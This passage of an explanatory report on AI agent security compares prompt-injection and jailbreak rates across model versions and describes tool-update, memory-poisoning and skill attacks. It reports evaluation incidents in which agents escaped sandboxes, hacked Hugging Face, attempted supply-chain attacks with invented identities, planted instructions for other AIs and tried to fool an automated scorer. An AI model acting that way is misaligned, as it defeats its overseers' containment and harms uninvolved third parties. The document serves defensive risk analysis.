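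Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so their results are easier to compare, and Fable 5 did better regardless of how many judges had to agree. But replacing Opus with Fable isn't a simple upgrade, because Anthropic sells Opus for everyday work and Fable for more complex tasks. The ranking also changes with the subject. Fable 5 had the lowest rate overall but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1 reached 45.6% on psychological manipulation, while Opus 4.8 was much weaker than the other two on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the newest model in the study already has a successor whose rates are unknown.

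Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models with the same attack software and judge. The software repeatedly altered and recombined jailbreak prompts and kept those that scored best against the target. Attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4.

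Mitra ran the software three times per model from different random starting points. Every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, even this complete separation gives a p-value of at least 0.10, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. In a simpler check, Mitra sent each model 400 unaltered harmful prompts. Success rates were much lower, but Gemma 3 was again the most vulnerable, at 11.3%, while the others were near 5%.

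These figures replace higher ones from the paper's first version, which counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The rates for Gemma 2, 3 and 4 were 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9% by that measure. Mitra now requires the response to be harmful as well, and has withdrawn the first version's claims of significance. The models rank in the same order under both definitions. A small judge model labels which responses are harmful, and a larger judge agreed with only 74% of the harmful labels in a sample.

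Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that adding this ability may have disrupted the model's earlier safety training. That is possible, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest rate. Each generation was larger than the last, and Google may also have changed its training data or methods. The experiment used only text attacks, so it can't show whether images became a weak point.

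Mitra also replayed the attacks developed against each generation against the other generations. Attacks developed against other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A company that reused its old attacks after upgrading to Gemma 3 would have seen a low success rate and missed most of the new model's weaknesses.

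OpenAI has found regressions in its own models too. Its system card for GPT-5.2 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests) reported that the "thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while the faster "instant" version did worse. OpenAI traced some of the instant version's failures to grading errors, but others appeared to be a real regression on requests about illicit activity. The models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a similar problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI noticed the problem and responded, but thezvi describes the regression as only partly mitigated.

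### Prompt injection across versions

The evidence on prompt injection is more favourable to new models. Mou and colleagues tested two pairs of older and newer models on ToolHazard, using six ways of presenting the attacker's instructions. They used software to check the final state of each environment and determine what the agent had done.

| Type of attack | GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro |
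|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1% → 1% | 5% → 4% |
| Important template | 71% → 51% | 56% → 23% |
| Multi-turn | 58% → 33% | 47% → 24% |
| Decision hijacking | 50% → 45% | 43% → 36% |
| Tool selection | 76% → 59% | 66% → 33% |
| Reasoning criteria | 30% → 45% | 33% → 63% |

The simple average of the attack success rates for the six types fell from 48% to 39% between the GPT models and from 42% to 30% between the Gemini models. Mou and colleagues call the safety gains marginal, which seems too harsh for the types where the rate fell by half. But if an attacker could find and use the most effective type for each model, the success rate would fall from 76% to 59% on the GPT models and only from 66% to 63% on the Gemini models. Most of Gemini's improvement would disappear because "reasoning criteria" became much more effective as the other types became less so.

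These tests are closer to the invoice agent's situation than the jailbreak studies are, but they don't cover images or web browsing.

Anthropic's own figures show a clearer improvement. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5, and the rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's models barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the test comes from an outside security firm, Gray Swan.

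TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against injections typed directly into the chat and higher rates against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Agent owners should give more weight to the results for attacks through tools.

Anthropic reports that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, and results for earlier models show how much the surrounding safeguards can contribute. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. A company that runs the same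 model in a different harness may not have those safeguards, and its rate could be closer to the rate without them.

An agent's security also depends on the tasks it performs. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An owner who is told only that a new model is "more secure" can't tell which of these settings improved.

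A new model's system card may report a lower attack success rate than its predecessor's partly because the test changed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts 33.6% of the time. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts. Some of this drop is probably real, but Gray Swan may have used different attacks in the two tests, so the figures don't measure how much the model improved. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is more reliable because both faced the same benchmark.

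### What a company can assume about a new model

On this evidence, a new model from a leading developer will often resist known prompt injections better than the one it replaces. An invoice company choosing between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would have a good reason to upgrade. The evidence on jailbreaks is more mixed, and the most recent model is sometimes the weakest. Neither pattern is regular enough for a company to predict how often attacks will succeed against its own agent. None of the independent studies here tested how often instructions hidden in an image divert successive versions of the same model while it is using tools, which is what the invoice company most needs to know.

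The company should therefore treat its old attack success rate as a measurement of the old version under particular attacks, safeguards and settings. After an upgrade, it can use that rate as a rough first guess, but the "Model" row of its threat model needs new results. Until it has them, the new model's reputation is not a good reason to relax other controls, such as the employee's approval of each payment. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why a lower average isn't enough. A company whose old tests left out "reasoning criteria" would have seen every rate it measured fall, and could have given the agent wider permissions just as that attack became nearly twice as likely to succeed.

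## How greater capability changes the possible harm

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a computer that can connect to an old file server. The company never gave the agent a password for that server, and when the agent was deployed, no available model could have broken in. The threat model therefore assumes that the agent can't read the server's files. Replacing the agent's model with a more skilled one could make that assumption false, even if the company adds no tools and no new attacker appears.

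The payment system enforces its limit whichever model the agent uses. Only the model's lack of skill protects the file server.

Greater skill also makes it less safe for a company to rely on the upper limit on losses that David C's approach provides, because that limit holds only if the payment system has no flaw that the agent could exploit.

### Hijacked agents and agents that overstep

An agent can also do harm without prompt injection, by exceeding its authority while pursuing the task its user assigned. If a supplier's website doesn't show its bank details, the agent might find a password in an old email and log in to the supplier's account. The invoice company's agent would then have broken into another firm's system, even though nobody had attacked the invoice company. When preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, OpenAI likewise planned separately for malicious people using the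 model and for the model taking unauthorised action.

The invoice company's threat model lists only people as adversaries, so it leaves out this second possibility. In the loss sum, the rate for such a path depends on how often the agent gets stuck, not on how often criminals attack. A filter for hidden instructions won't help, because there are none. Restricting what the agent can connect to helps in both cases.

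Whether an agent oversteps depends on both its capability (what it can do) and its propensity (how often it tries), and the two can change independently.

### How fast capability has grown

The research organisation METR measures capability by the length of the tasks agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating that time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

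METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. Errors in the estimated task times add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for them could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

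These horizons come mostly from software and research tasks. According to a January note by METR (2026), horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. At that ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a 6-to-15-minute horizon on visual tasks. This weakness offers little protection if the agent can also type commands, because it can then use its stronger software skills instead.

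The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. A single update can bring a large gain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the average pass rate on AISI's expert-level tasks rose from 52.4% for GPT-5.4 to 71.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

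AISI has also found that agents' measured capability rises when testers let them use more computing power. A company could therefore make its agent more capable without changing the model, by letting it work longer on each task.

### Open internet access in AISI's tests

AISI used to give agents open internet access during some cyber tests so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report* (August 2026), AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

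In late July, AISI ran 122 attempts at hacking challenges on simulated networks, using seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent invented several identities to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

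Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would overstep again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

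Mistakes in the test also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the open internet, because it was not clear that safety-trained models needed such instructions. Some agents overstepped even when they had the information to solve the task as intended.

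Smaller violations are common in these evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes attempted out-of-scope or prohibited actions in its cyber evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI also saw, for the first time, an agent use social engineering against real people. One agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them, so an agent that exceeds its limits can become a source of prompt injection against other systems.

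### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents caused a larger incident that month while the company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the company intended to isolate the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment separated from other systems. It had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package server. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had disabled the cyber safeguards it uses in its products.

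Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server and reached the public internet. They then found exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

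METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

| What OpenAI's arrangements relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents without direct internet access would stay offline | They got online through flaws in the package server |
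| Agents on separate tasks would work alone | They left messages for one another on the server they shared |
| Repairs after an outage on 4 July would contain the agents | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again on 8 July |
| Staff would stop a dangerous test | On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue |

The flaws in the package server existed before the attack, but they mattered much more once agents could find and combine them. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction. However, agents had already used the package server to get online in May, and an internal team had noticed, so the failure wasn't a complete surprise.

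Skill was only part of the cause. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around restrictions, and that the model increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure during one training run. Difficult tasks also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

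OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions, while METR concludes that their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the secret answers. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

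If METR is right, a threat model based only on who would want to steal Hugging Face's data would have missed the reason for the attack. When an agent oversteps, its target may depend on what is blocking its task, even if the target seems unimportant to the people who own it.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not verify OpenAI's report, and the earlier incidents during training were outside their scope.

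### Whether newer models overstep more often

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Its later assessment adds a fourth, from January. In all four, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database.

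Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the model's behaviour to recklessness and a bias towards evidence that justified continuing.

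In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Anthropic models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend in a different simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested them on difficult hacking tasks with apparent internet access. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, and the cyber classifiers were off. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios.

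These percentages depend on how the researchers built the test. They designed scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, and most runs began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They also suspect that Astra overstepped in some cases because it recognised the simulation. But some attacks stalled because the agent couldn't create an account before its budget ran out. A more capable agent, or the same agent with more time, might have gone further.

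Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often in early testing and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate with the added sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

In the same ten scenarios without the added sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra's questions would be a useful safeguard if a person answered them, but if the owner automates the replies, Astra could take actions that no person has approved.

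Anthropic and AISI used different models and scenarios, so their results don't contradict each other. They show that a company can't tell from an agent's capability how likely it is to overstep. A newer model may overstep less often but do more damage when it does.

### What the tests can tell an ordinary owner

These figures come from agents carrying out hacking tasks with safeguards disabled, and some of those tasks were faulty or impossible, so they are not rates for ordinary deployments. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production harness and instructions cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of over 100. Anthropic considers its models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to conduct a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million transcripts, including tests and training runs, and found no further case as serious as the four it had disclosed.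 These findings are reassuring, but they come from the developers themselves, and a company that builds its own harness may not have the same protections.

Rare failures can still matter when an agent handles many tasks. Suppose the invoice agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and oversteps on one in 10,000. That makes about five incidents a year, but a test of 100 typical invoices would turn up no incidents 99% of the time. The company could learn more by testing cases where the agent gets stuck, such as when a website won't load or a supplier's details don't match.

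The company can also check why each "cannot" in its threat model is true. If the reason is that the model lacks the skill, the entry needs a control that would also work on a more skilled model. For example, the company could disconnect the agent's computer from the old file server, much as OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection. It would also have to check every service that both machines can reach, because the agent might get to the server through one of them.

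## How new tools, updates and memory open attack paths

Connecting another tool to an agent can open a new attack path even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the invoice company narrows its nine pairs of input and action to the six that end in a payment draft or a saved note, because it doesn't consider opening a web page sensitive. Adding a chat tool that reads and sends messages adds one input and one action, which doubles the number of pairs to 4 × 3 = 12.

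A review of the chat tool alone would cover only one of the six new pairs, the one in which an incoming message makes the agent send another. The other five each combine the chat tool with something the company approved earlier. In general, an agent with m untrusted inputs and n sensitive actions has m × n pairs, and adding one input and one action creates m + n + 1 more. The same chat tool therefore takes more work to check on an agent that already has many tools. Even a full list of pairs leaves out longer paths, such as a doctored web page that leads to a false note and later to a wrong payment.

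### Tools that are harmless alone

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination of abilities that most often lets attackers steal data: an agent can access private data, read untrusted content, and communicate with the outside world. Three tools could each supply one of these abilities and pass their own reviews. Willison argues that MCP worsens the problem by encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. When researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors usually closed the route by which the data left, but no vendor can do that for a combination that a user has put together.

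Sometimes one tool supplies all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed code changes. In another case that Willison describes, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny text on a web page and had Google's Antigravity coding software read it. The model collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out through a second agent that controlled a browser.

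The invoice agent has had all three abilities since its first day: it reads strangers' invoices, holds suppliers' bank details, and opens web pages. A request for a web page can carry stolen data in the address, and the employee who approves payments would not see the request, so the company should have included opening web pages in its list of sensitive actions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

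- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" makes the rule broader than Willison's, because it covers a fraudulent payment or a deleted file even if no data leaves. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could read only trusted senders' messages (dropping A), work without real private data (dropping B), or send nothing until a person has checked the draft (restricting C). For the invoice agent, the employee's approval restricts C for payments. The company could restrict C for browsing by allowing only a fixed list of suppliers' addresses.

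Meta admits that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also treats each new session as a fresh start, but a note saved to the agent's memory on Monday can bring an attacker's words into a session on Friday. The company should therefore count any note drawn from outside material as an untrustworthy input under the rule.

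### The tool update gap

A tool can also change after the company has approved it. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, call the resulting weakness the tool update gap. It opens in four steps:

1. A developer publishes a harmless tool. The company reviews it, installs it and gives it permissions.
2. The developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's account, releases an update. The tool keeps its name, its description and its normal function, but the code now does something extra.
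3. The harness loads the new code and applies the old permissions.
4. The agent calls the tool during ordinary work. The extra code runs, and the tool returns the result that the agent expected.

Some harnesses ask the user to confirm each call. The user then approves the call without checking the code behind it.

A defence that reads only the model's context cannot detect the harm, because it happens inside the tool's own program. The context contains the tool's description, the agent's request and the tool's answer, which all look the same before and after the update. The model receives no hidden instruction and makes no unusual decision.

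This happened in 2025 with postmark-mcp, an email tool on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Postmark, the email company whose name the tool borrowed, an impostor built trust over 15 versions and then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the change took one line, in a tool downloaded about 1,500 times a week. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, a security researcher estimated that it may have affected 300 organisations, assuming that about a fifth of those who downloaded the tool were using it. The impostor deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

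Kan and colleagues built an attack called ETUDE to measure how reliably such updates work. They wrote their own tools, including one that tidies up text, and tested malicious updates in seven agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses), among them Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The updates were designed to send out a file of fake credentials, place an order through a test service or overwrite a research note. An attempt counted as successful only if the receiving server, the test service or the research note showed the intended effect.

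The headline attack success rate was 97.6%, and the agents still completed 95.9% of their legitimate tasks. In the main experiment, which covered 2,100 tasks with one model, the rates were 100.0% and 99.6%. The headline figures presumably also include tests with other models and tools, where the results were slightly lower.

Such high rates are unsurprising because the added code runs whenever the agent uses the tool correctly. In one set of tests, the attack failed mainly when the agent passed the tool badly formatted data, which also stopped the legitimate task. ETUDE shows that existing permissions carried over to new code in all seven frameworks, but it assumes that the attacker controls the tool's releases. In the loss sum, this path has a success term close to 1 and a rate that depends on how often developers turn malicious or lose control of their accounts. The experiment does not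 estimate that rate.

Kan and colleagues also submitted the malicious versions for review before first use, and an automated code reviewer that the researchers had added kept them from running in all 105 rounds. But if a company installs tools without review, an attacker can make the first version malicious instead of waiting for an update.

### How well checks catch a bad update

The researchers then tried three kinds of check on the updates themselves.

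| Check | Malicious updates | Legitimate updates |
|---|---|---|
| File similarity, strict limit | Stopped 3 of 3 | Stopped 22 of 40 |
| File similarity, loose limit | Stopped 1 of 3 | Stopped 0 of 40 |
| Code review by a language model, readable code | Stopped 98.3% | Stopped 0 of 100 |
| Code review by a language model, obfuscated code | Stopped 6.7% | Stopped 9 of 100 |
| Audit of the running tool | Raised an alert in 30 of 30 tests | Raised an alert in 0 of 30 tests |

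An integrity check can detect any change to a file, but it can't show whether the change is malicious. A company that allows only the approved version also blocks repairs until somebody reviews the new one. As a compromise, Kan and colleagues tried accepting an update if the new file was similar enough to the old one. No similarity threshold worked, because two of the three malicious updates changed the file less than any of the legitimate new features did.

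Code review worked well until the researchers obfuscated the code, making it hard to read without changing what it does. Honest developers also do this to protect their work from copying. After obfuscation, the attack succeeded 85.0% of the time despite the review. In this small test, two other scanners did no better, because neither distinguished malicious packages from legitimate ones. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every obfuscated one, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the reverse.

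Runtime auditing, which runs the tool in isolation and monitors its behavior, caught the obfuscated attacks too, but it can detect only what happens during the test. The researchers built a variant that stayed inactive in the audit environment. It passed all ten audits, then caused harm in all ten ordinary runs. Code review caught the readable form of this variant but missed the obfuscated form.

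Kan and colleagues describe broad auditing as costly. In a separate test, an audit took about 113 seconds, roughly six times as long as a code review, and cost less than one US cent in model fees. That would be manageable for a company with a handful of tools, although the time and fees would grow with the number of conditions it tried to cover. The company could also refuse obfuscated tools. It would lose some legitimate products, but reviewers could read the code of the tools it accepted.

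The paper recommends tying approval to the exact code that someone examined, so that any change cancels it. This is difficult for a tool that runs on its developer's server, where the company using it can't see the code. The paper also recommends restricting what a tool can do while it runs. For example, a program that straightens scanned invoices needs no internet connection. Without one, a malicious update could still alter the scans, but it couldn't send them to anyone directly.

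### Changes that the model reads

A malicious update to a tool's code differs from three other attacks that also outlast a single task.

| What the attacker changes | Does the model read it? | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's code | No | An ordinary call to the tool |
| A tool's description | Yes | The model follows the added instructions |
| A skill | It reads the instructions but often not the scripts | The model follows the instructions or runs a script |
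| Memory | Yes, in later sessions | The model saves a false note and later relies on it |

As a comparison, Kan and colleagues tested changed descriptions that asked the model to make an additional tool call. This attack succeeded only 20.2% of the time on average. With the same underlying model, the Claude Code harness made additional calls in 297 of 300 tasks, while the OpenCode harness made none in 300. A filter that reads the model's context at least has a chance of catching this attack, because the instructions appear in that context.

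A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent to do a particular kind of job. Many people download skills written by strangers. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed skills. Most are probably mistakes rather than sabotage, but an attacker can exploit either. Deng and colleagues also showed that a malicious skill could silently replace a legitimate one in OpenClaw, the personal agent that Chen, Tsai and colleagues hijacked with an image.

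### Poisoned memory and skills in OpenClaw

OpenClaw keeps files of remembered facts, information about its owner, rules for its own behaviour, and skills. It loads these files at the start of each session and can rewrite many of them itself. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker gets false material into these files. They ran OpenClaw on a real computer connected to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, using accounts they controlled and Stripe's test mode.

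In one case, they had the agent record a false memory that its owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. In a later session, when asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded customers without asking for confirmation. Without the false memory, the agent treated the same request as a significant financial step and asked first. A false note about a supplier's "usual" new bank account could mislead the invoice agent in the same way.

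The researchers tested 12 harmful outcomes, including refunds, leaked medical records and deleted files. They counted an attack as successful if the agent acted without refusing or asking a question. Across four models, the average success rate was 24.6% with no poisoning. It rose to 74.4% with false facts, 64.3% with changes to the files about the owner and the agent's rules, and 68.3% with malicious skills. The results for skills depended heavily on where the attacker put the harmful part.

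| Model | No poisoning | False facts in memory or conversation | Skill with harmful instructions | Skill with harmful script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 3.3% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.6 almost never followed harmful instructions that it could read in a skill, but it ran every harmful script without inspecting the code. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better on scripts because it occasionally read them and refused to run them.

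The invoice company shouldn't use these rates directly to calculate its losses. Wang and colleagues planted false memories by sending the agent messages that told it to update its files, and they assumed the owner had installed the skills. A fraudster who can only send an invoice would first have to get the agent to save a note, which may be much harder. There is little evidence from elsewhere. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports a success rate of about 29% for attacks that alter memory or other stored state in one variant, AutoClaw.

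Wang and colleagues also tested a security checklist that the agent consulted before acting. On Sonnet 4.5, it cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 17.5% for false facts, but only from 88.5% to 63.8% for malicious skills, because scripts run without the model's reasoning. Another defence told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory and identity files. The success rate of malicious changes fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but that of legitimate changes also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model.

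Wang and colleagues see a basic conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The conflict may be milder for the invoice agent. An employee could approve changes to suppliers' bank details, which are rare and important, while the agent records less sensitive facts, such as the layout of a supplier's invoices, without approval.

### When earlier context changes the model's behaviour

Context can affect security even if no attacker wrote it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, use "operational state" for the condition that earlier instructions or conversation create in a model. They took jailbreak prompts prepared for a fresh session and tried them after giving the model one of five ordinary personality descriptions. They tested three attacks on each of seven open-weight models.

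In 18 of the 21 pairs, at least one of the five states had a higher attack success rate than the fresh session. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% when the description made the model conscientious. But a state can also lower the success rate, which fell from 54% to as low as 2% for another attack on Llama-3.1-8B.

The count of 18 is close to what chance alone would produce. If the fresh session were one of six interchangeable states, at least one of the other five would have a higher rate in five-sixths of cases, or 17.5 of the 21 pairs (ignoring ties). The count therefore doesn't show that earlier context usually weakens a model, but a test in a fresh session can still miss the worst case by a wide margin. Practical roles had similar effects. In one test where the fresh-session rate was 14%, asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 percentage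 points, while a software performance role lowered it by 10.

Park and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and they used short descriptions rather than months of accumulated notes. Their models were also small and older. Still, an agent tested with an empty memory differs from the one that handles an invoice company's invoices. The company could run the same attacks on a copy of the agent with its real notes loaded.

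### Agents that rely on other agents

Companies are also starting to connect agents to one another. The survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes protocols for this, such as Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which link agents much as MCP links an agent to its tools.

If the invoice agent stopped checking suppliers' websites and instead asked each supplier's agent to confirm the bank details, a fraudster could send a supplier an email that makes its agent confirm the wrong account. The invoice company would receive that confirmation from a genuine business partner through a secure connection. Its tests and filters might find nothing wrong, because the message contains only a bank account number.

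The invoice company's security now depends on the supplier's model, tools, memory and updates, none of which it can inspect. A supplier could replace its model overnight and change the company's risk without telling anyone. The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If each of ten suppliers' agents independently had a 2% chance of being hijacked in a year, the chance of at least one being hijacked would be about 18%.

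OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. This check helps when an agent claims more authority than its owner gave it, but it doesn't reveal whether an attacker has misled an agent that has genuine authority.

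Delegation can also make human approval less informative. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that shows the first agent's general intention but hides that a second agent will call a payment service. The second agent may lack the context the first one used to check the request, and may assume the details are correct. Nguyen and colleagues produced their list of threats with the help of generative AI and had an expert review it. They didn't measure how often such failures happen, so the list is more useful for finding attack paths than for estimating losses.

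For the invoice company, a message from a supplier's agent is another untrusted input, even if the connection is secure. If the message changes the supplier's bank details, an employee can confirm the change by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had on file.

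## How attackers adapt to defences

A company decides when to change its agent's model or tools, but not when attackers change their methods. Suppose the invoice company buys a filter to block malicious invoices and tests it on 500 known examples. Five get through, so the company records an attack success rate of 1%. A fraudster whose invoice is blocked can reword it and try again. Once a wording works, the fraudster can keep using it, and most of those later invoices may get through.

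Let s(a, D) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence D. A test on a fixed set of n attacks estimates an average:

**fixed ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ s(aᵢ, D)**

Testing a defence D on a fixed set of attacks measures the average of s(a, D), the success rate of each attack a. An adaptive attacker has some number of tries to find the attack with the highest success rate, which can be close to one even when the average is close to zero. Fixed sets also tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, because their attacks are older than the defence and its developers may have trained it on similar examples.

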